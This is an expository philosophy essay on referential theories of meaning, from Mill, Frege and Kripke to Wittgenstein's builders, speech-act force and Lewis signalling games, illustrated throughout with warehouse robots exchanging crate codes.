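# Referential theories of meaning and their limits for communicating artificial agents

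## The view that a word means the thing it stands for

A referential theory of meaning holds that a symbol means the object, property or state of affairs it stands for, which philosophers call its referent. On this view, "Venus" means a certain planet, "hot" means a certain property, and "Venus is hot" means that the planet has the property. Philosophers developed the theory for human languages, and especially for proper names, between the mid-nineteenth century and the 1970s. It now matters to engineers too, because robots and programs send each other symbols, and anyone who designs or studies such systems needs some account of what the symbols mean and what it takes for the receiving machine to understand them.

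The theory is attractive because it explains how a short message can inform someone about a thing that is out of sight. It fits less obviously when a message is an order, settles who will do what in a joint plan, or simply triggers a behaviour in the receiver. Much of the communication between artificial agents is of these kinds.

John Stuart Mill gave the basic argument for tying words to things rather than to thoughts about things in *Of Names*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He was responding to Thomas Hobbes's suggestion that words are signs of our conceptions. Mill replied that someone who says the sun is the cause of day is expressing a belief about the sun itself, not claiming that the idea of the sun causes the idea of day. "Sun" should therefore be considered the name of the sun.

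### Three claims that travel together

People who argue about the theory often have different claims in mind. It helps to give them separate names:

1. The content claim: the content of a symbol, which is what it adds to a message, is its referent.
2. The fixing claim: some fact, for instance about the symbol's users or its history, fixes which referent it has.
3. The communication claim: communication succeeds because sender and receiver attach the same referent to the symbol.

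The content claim and the fixing claim concern different questions. A semantic theory assigns contents to expressions, while a metasemantic theory states the facts that give expressions those contents. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing" the two topics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) follows him in separating them. The encyclopedia gives the example of an anthropologist, who can fully describe a community's table manners without explaining how those manners came to govern that community.

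One can accept some of the claims and reject others. The German logician Gottlob Frege agreed that names have referents and that something fixes them, but denied that the referent is the content. Other philosophers accept the content claim but think there is no informative explanation of why a word has the referent it does. Two people could also attach the same referent to a word and still misunderstand each other. The communication claim would then need revising even if the content claim were true.

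For artificial agents, the claim about communication is the least certain. An engineer can specify what a code means, for example that 17 stands for a certain crate, but this does not show whether the robots work well together because they share referents.

### From referents to truth conditions

Frege worked out how the referents of words combine into something a speaker can assert. He asked what each word contributes to the truth or falsity of the sentences that contain it. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false, because the first name stands for a man who was the 44th president and the second for a man who was not. The name therefore contributes the man it stands for. The predicate must then contribute something that determines, given the man, whether the sentence is true. The natural candidate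 is a function from objects to truth values, which returns "true" for some objects and "false" for the rest.

Take the sentence "crate 17 is in bay 4". Write c for the crate, and F for the function that returns "true" for anything in bay 4 and "false" for everything else. Then:

"Crate 17 is in bay 4" is true if and only if F(c) = true, that is, if and only if crate 17 is in bay 4.

This is the sentence's truth condition, or how the world must be for the sentence to be true. The derivation is informative, even though the result looks trivial because English appears on both sides. "And" can stand for a function that takes two truth values and returns "true" only if both are true, and "not" for a function that swaps true and false. A short list of such entries yields truth conditions for sentences nobody has yet uttered. Frege thought that something of this sort had to be possible, since people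 understand sentences they have never heard before.

But functions of this kind are too coarse to be meanings. W. V. Quine asked readers to suppose that every animal with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" then stand for the same function, yet "every animal with a heart has a kidney" is informative and "every animal with a heart has a heart" is not. Referentialists usually reply that the phrases stand for properties instead, and that having a heart and having a kidney are different properties even if the same animals have both. Bertrand Russell had proposed in 1903 that the proposition a sentence expresses is made up of the actual objects, properties and relations the sentence is about. On this view, the content of the crate sentence has two constituents, the crate and the property of being in bay 4.

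Philosophers call the resulting view Millian-Russellian, which slightly misrepresents Mill. In the passage on names in the Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation*, Mill distinguishes what a word denotes from what it connotes. "White" denotes snow, paper and all other white things, and connotes the attribute of whiteness. A proper name denotes its bearer but connotes nothing. The town of Dartmouth lies at the mouth of the river Dart, but it could keep its name if sand choked the river mouth or an earthquake moved it. Mill compared a name to the chalk mark that a robber in the *Arabian Nights* puts on a house to find it again. The mark has a purpose but, Mill thought, no meaning. Modern Millians hold that the meaning of a name is its bearer, whereas Mill held that proper names have no meaning and that the meaning of every other word lies in its connotation. He also criticised Hobbes for treating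 each statement as a claim that two names are marks for one thing. Mill allowed that this explains "Tully is Cicero" but found it sadly inadequate for nearly everything else.

### Ten bits about a crate

Two robots work in a warehouse with 64 crates and 16 bays, and each stores the same numbered map. Six binary digits pick out a crate (2⁶ = 64) and four pick out a bay (2⁴ = 16), so "Crate 17 is in bay 4" takes ten bits. A greyscale photograph of the bay, 640 by 480 pixels at eight bits each, takes 2,457,600 bits. Compressing it by a factor of a hundred would still leave about 25,000, and the receiver would then have to work out which crate the picture showed. The referentialist can explain simply why ten bits are enough. Each number stands for the same crate or bay for both robots, so one robot can go straight to a crate that only the other has seen.

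The other bits are in the map. Suppose that the record of each crate (its size, weight and owner, say) takes 100 bits and the coordinates of each bay take 32. The map then takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 32 = 6,912 bits. Without it, the sender would have to describe the crate and the place in full every time, using 132 bits a message. The map saves 122 bits per message, so by the 57th message it has saved more bits than it takes up. If the robots exchanged only a dozen messages, the map would take up more bits than it saved.

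The receiver also stores the format. Both robots treat the first six bits as a crate and the last four as the bay it occupies, so none of the ten bits has to stand for "is in". If they also wanted to report where a crate used to be or is due to go, they would need extra bits. The conversation so far can save bits too. If any crate can be in any bay, the warehouse has 16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and the message leaves 2²⁵² of them open. This reduces the possibilities by a factor of sixteen, which is equivalent to four bits. The other six bits only identify the crate, and a robot that has just asked "where is crate 17?" can do without them.

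Mill noticed the same thing about names. According to the Logic Museum text, telling a traveller that a city is York may inform them that the Minster is there, but only because of what they have already heard about York. A robot whose record lists crate 17 as glassware can conclude from the message that there is glassware in bay 4. If the record is out of date, the conclusion is false even though the message was true. If one robot numbers the crates from 0 and the other from 1, the same number will refer to different crates, and the receiver will fetch the wrong one.

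The example supports the communication claim under fairly specific conditions: the message is a report, the stock of objects is fixed, and both parties have stored the map in advance. It doesn't cover what the receiver should do next. The same ten digits could be an order to put crate 17 in bay 4, with the same referents. In Eric Werner's later theory of communicating agents, a change in the receiver's intentions is part of understanding such a message.

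### Two names for one planet

In 1892 Frege asked how it can be informative to learn that the Evening Star is the Morning Star, since both are the planet Venus. If the content of a name is its bearer, then "The Evening Star is the Morning Star" has exactly the same content as "The Evening Star is the Evening Star". Yet only the first states something astronomers had to discover. The problem is worse for reports of belief. Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is Clark Kent and does not believe that Clark Kent is Superman, although on the referential theory the two beliefs have the same content.

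This problem can also arise in the warehouse. Suppose two cameras have registered one crate twice, as crate 17 and as crate 40. A robot that receives "crate 17 is crate 40" should merge the two records and stop searching for a second crate, while a robot that receives "crate 17 is crate 17" should do nothing, even though the referents are the same in both messages.

Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a referent. The sense is a mode of presentation, or way of thinking of the object, which the name contributes to the thought a sentence expresses. He compared the referent to the moon, the sense to the image of the moon inside a telescope, and each person's private idea to the image on the observer's retina. The telescope image shows the moon from only one viewpoint, but several people can look at it, just as several people can grasp one sense. A sense has at most one referent,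 but many senses can share the same one. Frege seems to have accepted that two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understood both could judge one true without judging the other true.

Referentialists such as Nathan Salmon reply that people can believe the same proposition under different guises. On his view, Lois does believe that Clark Kent is Superman, but not under the guise those words would call up in her. David Braun and Jennifer Saul attribute our intuition that she doesn't believe it to a failure to connect information that we store under separate mental representations. Fregeans face awkward cases too. Salmon imagines a diner who thinks the "catsup" at one restaurant and the "ketchup" at another are different sauces. The diner can believe that catsup is catsup without believing that catsup is ketchup, so by Frege's test the two words must differ in sense, even though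 they are as clear a pair of synonyms as any in English.

The replies may well save the content claim, but they do so by attributing the difference between the two messages to how the receiver stores the object, whether as a guise, a mental file or a database record. This is a real concession for explaining why a message had the effect it had, because the effect depends on the record.

An example that Brian Loar published in 1976 directly challenges the communication claim. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is being interviewed on the television in front of them, but neither has noticed that it is him. Smith, meaning the man on the screen, says "He is a stockbroker." Jones thinks Smith is still talking about the man on the train. Jones has identified the right person and the right property but has still misunderstood Smith. *Referential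 Intentions and Communicative Luck* (2017) concludes that the hearer must assign the right referent "in the right way".

Loar and others took the case as evidence for Frege's view. Ray Buchanan answered in 2014 that the extra requirement comes from the speaker's intentions about how the hearer should understand the remark, so the content of "he" can still be just the man. *Referential Intentions and Communicative Luck* disputes that answer. Whoever is right about content, a shared referent does not seem to be enough for understanding. The crate example doesn't show this because the robots' maps are identical and list each crate once, so the robots have only one way to pick out each crate.

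### Names without a bearer, and the word "if"

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that there was another planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet close to the sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for years, but there is no such planet. If the content of a name is its referent, "Vulcan" has no content, and it is hard to see what the astronomers believed or told each other. Yet they do seem to have told each other something. The communication claim does not explain how one astronomer could direct another's telescope with the name "Vulcan" as easily as with "Neptune".

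The classic way out comes from Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, which deals with phrases such as "the present King of France". Russell denied that such a phrase has any meaning on its own. What has a meaning is the whole sentence, and a proper analysis of the sentence breaks the phrase up. "The present King of France is bald" becomes "one and only one thing is now King of France, and that thing is bald". With K for "is now King of France" and B for "is bald", the analysis in modern notation is:

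∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

Nothing in the formula stands for a king, so "The King of France is bald" is meaningful even though nobody is King of France. It is also false, for lack of a king. Russell could also explain why the King of France is neither on the list of bald things nor on the list of things that are not bald. "The King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is one King of France and he is not bald, but true if it denies that there is one King of France who is bald.

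Russell extended the treatment to ordinary names, which he took to be abbreviated descriptions. "Vulcan does not exist" then means that no single planet between Mercury and the sun disturbs Mercury's orbit, which is true. Kripke points out in *Naming and Necessity* that this left Russell with almost no genuine names in ordinary language, perhaps only "this" and "that" when a speaker uses them for something directly present. Russell's account thus keeps the referential theory, but mostly for predicates such as "planet" and "disturbs". Present-day Millians who want to keep ordinary names as genuine names need a different account of "Vulcan". Braun proposed in 1993 that a sentence with an empty name expresses a proposition with a gap in it.

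Some words do not look like names at all. Nobody can point to an "if", for example. Frege's method still supplies a candidate referent, a function that takes two truth values and returns "false" only when the first is "true" and the second is "false". Logic textbooks treat "if" this way, though the treatment only roughly fits much of English. But little remains of the idea of standing for something, since a teacher cannot show a learner this function as she could show him a crate. Referentialists can use "referent" for whatever a word contributes to truth conditions, which is convenient for semantics but makes it less clear what contact with the referent could explain. Or they can limit the theory to names and predicates, and leave words like "if" to another theory.

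### How a name gets its bearer

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers in this tradition thought that a name is connected to its bearer by some description, or a loose cluster of them. Everyday conversation makes this view appealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of a listener who knows two people called Boris and asks which one the speaker means. The speaker can answer, "The former Prime Minister." Ruth Barcan Marcus disagreed with the view in 1961, suggesting that names are mere tags, but it was Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures that changed the prevailing opinion.

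One of Kripke's arguments is that a description true of someone might not have been true of him. Aristotle might have become a shoemaker instead of the greatest philosopher of antiquity, but he would still have been Aristotle, so "Aristotle" does not mean "the greatest philosopher of antiquity". Another argument is that people can refer to someone they cannot uniquely describe. Many people know of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist "or something", which fits thousands of people, but Kripke thinks that they still refer to Feynman. His best-known argument is that people can refer to someone they describe wrongly. Suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that his friend Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the proof ever since. If someone believes only that Gödel proved the theorem, the description theory implies that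 this person has been talking about Schmidt all along, which Kripke finds plainly wrong. He also gives a real example. Most people believe that Giuseppe Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but people who make this mistake are not thereby talking about Dedekind.

Kripke explained what a name refers to by its history rather than by descriptions. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A later speaker in the chain still refers to that person, even after forgetting where the name came from. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous one used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor.

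This answers the question of how a name's referent is fixed, but it leaves room to revive the claim that a name means the thing it stands for. Kripke criticized Frege for using "sense" for both the meaning of a name and the way its referent is fixed. A description can fix a name's referent without giving the name's meaning. For example, Le Verrier may have introduced "Neptune" as a name for the planet that disturbed certain orbits, but he could still have said, without contradiction, that Neptune might never have disturbed anything.

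In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) extended the argument to words for kinds of substance. Putnam argued against holding two assumptions together, that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines what the word applies to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and a duplicate there could have had all the same thoughts and experiences associated with the word "water", yet the person here would have been referring to H₂O and the duplicate to the other compound. Putnam concluded that no notion of meaning satisfies both assumptions. Putnam also argued that speakers divide the work of identifying what a word applies to. Most people who talk about gold cannot tell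 it from a good imitation, and they rely on the few who can. A robot in the warehouse could likewise pass on reports about crate 17 without a sensor able to recognise it, provided that the scanner at the gate can.

Kripke said he had offered a better picture, not a theory, and the gaps he left matter more for machines than for people. A causal chain is not enough to fix what a name refers to. One may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint. Kripke closes this gap by appealing to each speaker's intention to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and he takes that intention as given. It is unclear whether a robot that copies a code from another robot's table has any such intention. Another gap is what philosophers call the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". The Stanford Encyclopedia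 of Philosophy uses the example of water. If people introduced the word in front of a pool of H₂O, what made it a word for that substance, and not for liquid in general or for colourless liquid? The same ambiguity arises when a camera assigns the label 17 to whatever is in front of it, since the label could refer to the crate, the stack it belongs to or the spot on the floor.

### Meaning as use

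The main rival to the referential theory is the use theory, which holds that a symbol's meaning lies in how its senders and receivers use it. The view is associated with the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who objected that naming things is only one of many uses of words. Paul Horwich's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, explains "red" by a disposition to accept "that is red" in response to the kind of experience that red surfaces normally produce. It explains "and" by dispositions to draw certain inferences, so "and" doesn't have to name an object. Robert Brandom's version appeals to the moves that a community treats as correct. Both versions can accept that "crate 17" refers to a crate, since a pattern of use might be what fixes the referent. They differ from the referential theory over whether reference explains use or the reverse. A referentialist says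 the second robot drives to the right crate because the code stands for that crate. A use theorist thinks that, insofar as the code stands for the crate, it does so because one robot sends it after scanning that crate and the other responds by driving there.

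## Words that give orders: Wittgenstein's builders and speech acts

The best-known examples in favour of the use theory come from the opening pages of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The book begins with a passage in which Augustine remembers learning to speak. His elders named an object and moved towards it, and he worked out from their gestures, faces and tone of voice which thing the sound stood for. By hearing words in their places in various sentences, he gradually learned what they signified, and he used them to express his own desires. Wittgenstein found in this a picture of language in which words name objects and sentences are combinations of names. This picture leads easily to the content claim, extended to every word in the language.

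Augustine may not have held the view of language that Wittgenstein finds in his writing. Hacker, in *I should have liked to produce a good book*, points out that Wittgenstein could accept most of the passage, since adults do name things they turn towards and children do learn from gestures. Johannessen, in *While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)*, adds that Augustine heard words "in their proper places" in sentences, which suggests that he gave grammar a role as well as naming. But many other philosophers have put names first, including Hobbes, Locke and Mill, whom Hacker quotes.

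### Five red apples and four kinds of stone

Wittgenstein imagines sending someone shopping with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", then looks up "red" in a table and finds a colour sample beside it. He recites the number words up to "five", and for each one he takes an apple of that colour from the drawer. He does something different with each of the three words. When an imaginary objector asks what "five" means, Wittgenstein replies that the question was only how the shopkeeper uses the word, not what it means.

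A referentialist could answer that "five" stands for the number five, as Frege thought. But someone who knew only this would not know to take one apple for each number word as he counts to five. Perhaps nobody knows which number "five" stands for until he can count out objects. In that case, the ability to count explains what the shopkeeper does, and the referent adds little to the explanation.

Wittgenstein designs his next example to fit Augustine's description. A builder, A, works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and his assistant, B, passes him the stones in the order he needs them. Their language has four words, one for each kind of stone. A calls out a word, and B brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Children learn the language partly by watching a teacher point at a stone and say its name. Wittgenstein grants that this teaches them to associate the word with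 the thing, but adds that "with different training" the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares it to joining a rod to a lever, which makes a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is there.

Suppose a teacher trains three assistants with the same stones and the same words. She teaches one to fetch a stone of the kind she names, another to count the stones of that kind in the yard, and the third to keep away from them. All three pair "slab" with slabs, but when builder A calls "Slab!" only one of them brings him anything. There are 24 ways to pair four words with four kinds of stone, one to one. If an assistant responds to all four words in the same one of the three ways, the training could produce 72 different assistants. If A knows the pairing, he can rule out all but three of them, but he still doesn't know whether his assistant will bring him a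 slab.

The example therefore shows that a word's referent does not determine the right response to it. It does not show that "slab" has no referent, or that its meaning is only the response. Hertzberg, in *Rhees on the Unity of Language*, reads the builders as a concession to Augustine, in which Wittgenstein grants for the sake of argument that all words designate physical objects and describes the language that would result. That language is far poorer than any human language, yet a child could not learn it from pointing alone, because the words designate stones only as part of an activity that pointing does not convey.

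Wittgenstein then enlarges the language with the letters of the alphabet, which the builders use as the shopkeeper used number words. He also adds "this" and "there", which go with a pointing gesture, and some colour samples. A can now call "d, slab, there" while he shows B a sample and points to a place. B takes four slabs of that colour, one for each letter up to d, and carries them there. Children have to memorise the letters in order. A teacher may point when teaching "there", but speakers also point whenever they use the word, which they don't have to do with "slab".

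Wittgenstein allows us to say that "d" stands for a number and "there" for a place, and thinks this useful for correcting someone who takes "c" for a kind of stone. He only denies that describing the words in the same form makes their uses any more alike. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by insisting, likewise, that every tool modifies something and that a ruler modifies our knowledge of a thing's length. Wittgenstein thinks the word "signify" is most straightforward when an object carries a mark and A shows B the mark, which is roughly how crate numbers work in the warehouse. Johannessen remarks that few of the labels people stick on things are names, and that many are more like "half price" or "to be fetched tomorrow".

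This enlarged language poses little difficulty for a referentialist. In a referential theory, "d" can refer to the number four and "there" to whatever place the speaker is pointing at. But the theory would still have to explain why B counts out slabs and carries them anywhere.

### Whether four words make a language

Wittgenstein asks his readers to conceive of the four calls as a complete language, and even as the whole language of a tribe. Hacker finds this inconceivable. People who cut stone and put up buildings would also greet each other, share meals and have some way of deciding who gets the house, and he thinks they couldn't do so with four words. They would need at least a sign of negation to correct their children. Johannessen argues that if the builders really had no other language, they would not be human beings. He also asks whether "slab" means "what is for dinner?" when they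 get home. Unless we know how else they use the word, we don't know that it is our word "slab".

Rush Rhees, Wittgenstein's student and friend, had a different complaint. As Hertzberg explains it, Rhees thought that a child who learns to speak learns to tell people things, and that this is more than mastering a technique. Someone who tells you something may be sincere or deceiving you, and Rhees saw no such distinction in playing a game. Hertzberg draws a comparison with teaching a dog to fetch on command, where the training has succeeded if the dog fetches whether it feels like it or not. B's training seems much the same.

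Harris, in *Wittgenstein on 'Primitive' Languages*, goes further and denies that the builders' language consists of orders. Nothing in it distinguishes an order from a statement, so a reader who hears "Slab!" as an imperative is importing the grammar of English or German. Wittgenstein had tried to forestall worries about completeness by asking whether our own language was complete before it had the symbols of chemistry. Harris thinks this misses the point, because adding chemical symbols is nothing like adding a way to tell orders from statements. Leaving out that distinction is like describing a clock's works without its hands, which fails to describe even a simple clock.

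These are good objections to calling the builders' system a complete human language. They weaken the argument about pairing much less, because it only needs one party to make signals and another to act on them. Engineers often build systems like that, and nobody expects warehouse robots to talk about anything beyond their work. Hacker too thinks that Wittgenstein's overall argument succeeds despite the flaws in its opening.

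Hacker also doubts that the builders illustrate the view they are meant to, because their language has no sentences made up of several names. And if the meaning of "slab" were the object it stands for, we could say that the meaning of "slab" has just broken, which is nonsense. A referentialist who follows Russell can reply to this last objection that a general word like "slab" stands for a property, which doesn't break when a slab does.

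### "Slab!" and "Bring me a slab"

A referentialist might try to explain the fetching by reference alone, treating "Slab!" as short for "Bring me a slab". The longer sentence has words for bringing and for the person who wants the slab, so the call would have all the referents it needs, although A leaves most of them unspoken.

Wittgenstein questions whether "Slab!" is short for "Bring me a slab". The builders have no such longer sentence, so he asks why we shouldn't call it a lengthening of "Slab!" instead. One answer is that anyone who shouts "Slab!" really means the longer sentence, but Wittgenstein asks how he does this, since he doesn't have to say it to himself. Wittgenstein then asks what makes "Bring me a slab" four words rather than one long one. He answers that English also contains "Hand me a slab", "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs", whether or not the speaker is thinking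 of them. A foreigner who had often heard the order might take it for a single word, pronounce it a little oddly, and still give the order. So "Slab!" is elliptical in English because English grammar contains a longer form to compare it with, which the builders' language lacks.

Lugg (2010), in *But What About This?*, warns against finding a theory of meaning in these remarks. On Lugg's reading, Wittgenstein merely observes that the call can count as both a word and a sentence, and then puts questions to anyone who thinks the missing words matter philosophically. Lugg may be right about Wittgenstein's intentions, but the questions are still awkward for a referentialist who relies on unspoken words, especially if the receiver is a machine. A robot that fetches a slab on receiving the code 01 does so because of its program, and its input contains no hidden verb.

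Even if "Slab!" is expanded to "Bring me a slab", the referents of the words don't make it an order. "Bring", "me" and "slab" have the same referents in "you bring me a slab every morning", which describes what someone does without giving an order. In another of Wittgenstein's games, A asks how many slabs are in a pile and B reports, "Five slabs." A could use the same two words, even in the same tone of voice, to order five slabs. According to Wittgenstein, the report differs from the order in the part that uttering the words plays in the game.

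### Dividing an utterance into content and force

Referentialists can accept all this and still have a good reply. They can divide what a speaker does into two components, the content and the force. The content is what the utterance is about and how it represents things as being, and the force is what the speaker does with it, such as asserting it or ordering that it be made true. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" then share a content and differ in force:

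assert (the door is closed)

order (the door is closed)

Reference has the job of explaining the content, and something else explains the force.

Frege had already separated a thought from the act of asserting it, and his logical notation had a special sign for assertion. Someone who says "if the door is closed, the room is warm" does not assert that the door is closed. But "the door is closed" must have the same content there as it has on its own, or we could not combine it with the conditional to conclude that the room is warm. Frege thought that an assertion and a yes-or-no question could share a thought, but he did not extend this to orders. J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) drew attention to the many acts people perform in speaking, such as warning, promising and naming a ship, and made "force" the usual term. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle wrote the general form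 as F(p), where F is the force and p is the proposition. His examples included "Sam smokes habitually", "Does Sam smoke habitually?" and "Sam, smoke habitually!", which all refer to Sam and ascribe the same habit to him.

If the wind blows the door shut, the door is closed but nobody has obeyed the order to close it. Strictly, the order's content is that the hearer closes the door, so the matching report should be "you will close the door". Searle accordingly took the content of a request to be a future act of the hearer.

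The division also reduces what the agents have to learn. With 64 crates and 16 bays, the warehouse robots can express 1,024 contents of the form "crate x is in bay y". One more bit, set to 0 for a report and 1 for an order, gives them 2,048 messages without their having to learn the crate numbers twice. The division also explains the case of the three assistants in the yard, who agree about which stones the word picks out but differ in what they have learned to do about them.

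Wittgenstein criticized Frege's version of the division. He argued that we can rewrite any statement as "It is asserted: such-and-such is the case", but the words "It is asserted" are then superfluous. We could also write every statement as a question followed by "Yes", as in "Is it raining? Yes!", and this would not show that every statement contains a question. He accepted that an assertion sign can usefully distinguish an assertion from a question or a piece of fiction, but he rejected the idea that a speaker performs two actions, first entertaining a thought and then asserting it. A referentialist can agree, because the division has to explain how messages resemble and differ from one another, and it can do so even if the speaker doesn't go through two steps.

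### Two identical lists

The difference between reporting a content and ordering it is usually explained with an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. At the end, the two lists may be identical, with the same referents throughout. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket, because changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list would not correct his mistake.

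Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A report should match the world, while the hearer of an order should make the world match the order. Searle later used the idea to help sort speech acts into five basic classes. Wittgenstein, by contrast, had said there are countless kinds of sentence, and his examples included giving orders, guessing riddles, cursing and praying.

The sentence "Crate 17 will be in bay 4 by noon" could be a forecast, an order or a promise. If the crate is somewhere else at noon, the forecast was wrong, the robot that received the order failed to carry it out, or the robot that made the promise broke it. The words have the same referents in each case, and the world fails to match them in the same way. So direction of fit depends on who is responsible for the mismatch and what would count as putting it right, not just on whether words and world agree.

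Frost (2012) argues from the philosophy of action that the notion of direction of fit is hopeless, because it treats thinking about the world and acting on it as mirror images when they are not. Frost instead develops Anscombe's own distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, and explains it by norms that partly make up the mental activity. This may be too harsh on a useful label. But if the label is shorthand for rules about who must correct what, it belongs to the side of language that the use theory emphasises, and we can't work out those rules from what the words refer to.

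### How much the reply saves

The reply saves the content claim. A referentialist can say that the theory was only ever about content, and that orders and reports pose no problem for it because their contents work in the same way. The reply works even better for the original four calls. B always fetches, so every difference between his responses to "Slab!" and "Beam!" comes from a difference in reference. Because the force stays constant, a designer can build it into the receiver and then ignore it.

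The communication claim holds up less well. A and B could attach the same referents to "Five slabs" and still misunderstand each other, with B noting down the number while A waits for his slabs. They must also agree on the force of the words, in this case whether they are a report or an order. B could make this mistake while thinking of slabs in exactly the right way, unlike the hearer in Loar's stockbroker example, who identified the right man but thought of him in the wrong way.

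Naming the act of ordering doesn't make a message an order. Suppose the force had a referent of its own, so that the robots' extra bit stood for ordering just as 17 stands for a crate. The message's content would then be that the sender orders crate 17 into bay 4. A third robot could report that content to a fourth, or ask whether it was true, without ordering anything. For the message to be an order, the bit has to cause the receiver to treat it as one. A referentialist might say that the bit stands for a function from contents to changes in the receiver's plans. This is the same move that gave "if" a referent, and it stretches the word "referent" just as far. It also leaves little to dispute, since Eric Werner's later theory explains force by what a message changes in the receiver.

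It is also hard to say what the content of a very simple signal is, such as the builder's "Slab!" If the call is an order, its content should be that B brings A a slab. But the only word in it stands for slabs, and the bringing comes from B's training. Reference supplies only part of the content, and use supplies the rest as well as the force. One could instead treat the call as a report that A needs a slab, which B has learned to act on. Harris's objection applies here, since nothing in the four-word language favours one description over the other. Some later theorists hold that such signals are both reports and commands.

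### Russell's remark of 1940

Most of this discussion treats reports as the basic case and orders as something a theory of meaning has to add. Russell once suggested the opposite. In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), he wrote that in adult life all speech is, "in intention, in the imperative mood". He thought that what looks like a statement should have "know that" in front of it, because people know many things and assert only those they want their hearers to know. Charles Hamblin, in a 1987 book on imperatives, commented that the passage did not show Russell "at his philosophical best".

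Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, defends a modified version that concerns acts. It holds that whatever makes an act an assertion also makes it a directive, an attempt to get someone to do something. Schiller doesn't believe that "I'm going to the store" literally means "know that I'm going to the store", since declarative and imperative sentences contribute differently to a conversation. The argument combines two widely held views. One is that a speaker's intentions determine which speech act she performs. The other is Robert Stalnaker's view that an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, the body of information that the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation.

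The argument depends on the word "accept". Stalnaker imagines Alice telling Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man is drinking Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because that would only interrupt the conversation. For this practical reason, he accepts that the man has a martini without believing it. Schiller takes a directive to be an attempt to get someone to do something for practical reasons. If an assertion is an attempt to get someone to accept something, and people accept things for practical reasons, then an assertion is a directive to act as though something were true. Schiller gives the analogy of a crew rowing through dangerous water. The rowers need someone at the front who knows where the debris is, but what they need from one another is to steer as if it were there, so a rower who has the right belief but plans to act on a wrong one is no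 use to them.

Schiller concedes that the thesis fails if assertions are meant to produce belief, as H. P. Grice held, because beliefs should be based on evidence rather than convenience. He also concedes that the argument may cover only conversations that are joint inquiries, since people sometimes simply want to be believed, for example when they tell a friend that they care. A reader who finds the conclusion implausible could take it as a reason to reject Stalnaker's account of assertion, and Schiller is open to that.

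Even if Schiller is right, the two kinds of message still differ in practice. A robot that receives the report "crate 17 is in bay 4" updates its map, and may do nothing more until it needs crate 17. A robot that receives the order has to start driving, unless the crate is already there. The thesis also doesn't undermine the content claim, since a hearer who is to act as though something is true has to know what that something is. Russell's remark instead challenges the assumption that a theory of reporting should come first and that orders can be explained later.

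## Signalling games since 1969: measuring what a signal says about the world

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis set out to show how a signal can get its meaning purely by convention, an idea that Quine had attacked. His starting example, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, and Paul Revere was to act accordingly. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

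### Two bays and two lights

Lewis turned such cases into what philosophers now call a signalling game. The smallest version fits in the warehouse. A scout robot can see whether a crate is in bay 1 (state w1) or bay 2 (state w2), which are equally likely, but it cannot carry anything. A carrier robot can drive to bay 1 (act a1) or bay 2 (act a2), but it sees only the scout's light, which is either red (signal m1) or blue (signal m2). Both robots earn a point if the carrier drives to the right bay:

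| | a1: drive to bay 1 | a2: drive to bay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w1: crate in bay 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| w2: crate in bay 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The scout has four possible rules, since it can flash either colour in either state, and the carrier also has four. Of the sixteen combinations, two succeed every time:

- w1 → red → a1, and w2 → blue → a2
- w1 → blue → a1, and w2 → red → a2

These are the game's two signalling systems. Another two combinations fail every time. In the remaining twelve, at least one robot does the same thing whatever it sees, so the carrier finds the crate half the time. Only in the signalling systems would either robot always lose by changing its rule alone. The meanings are conventional in the sense that nothing about red suits it to bay 1, and the robots would earn just as much if both swapped the colours.

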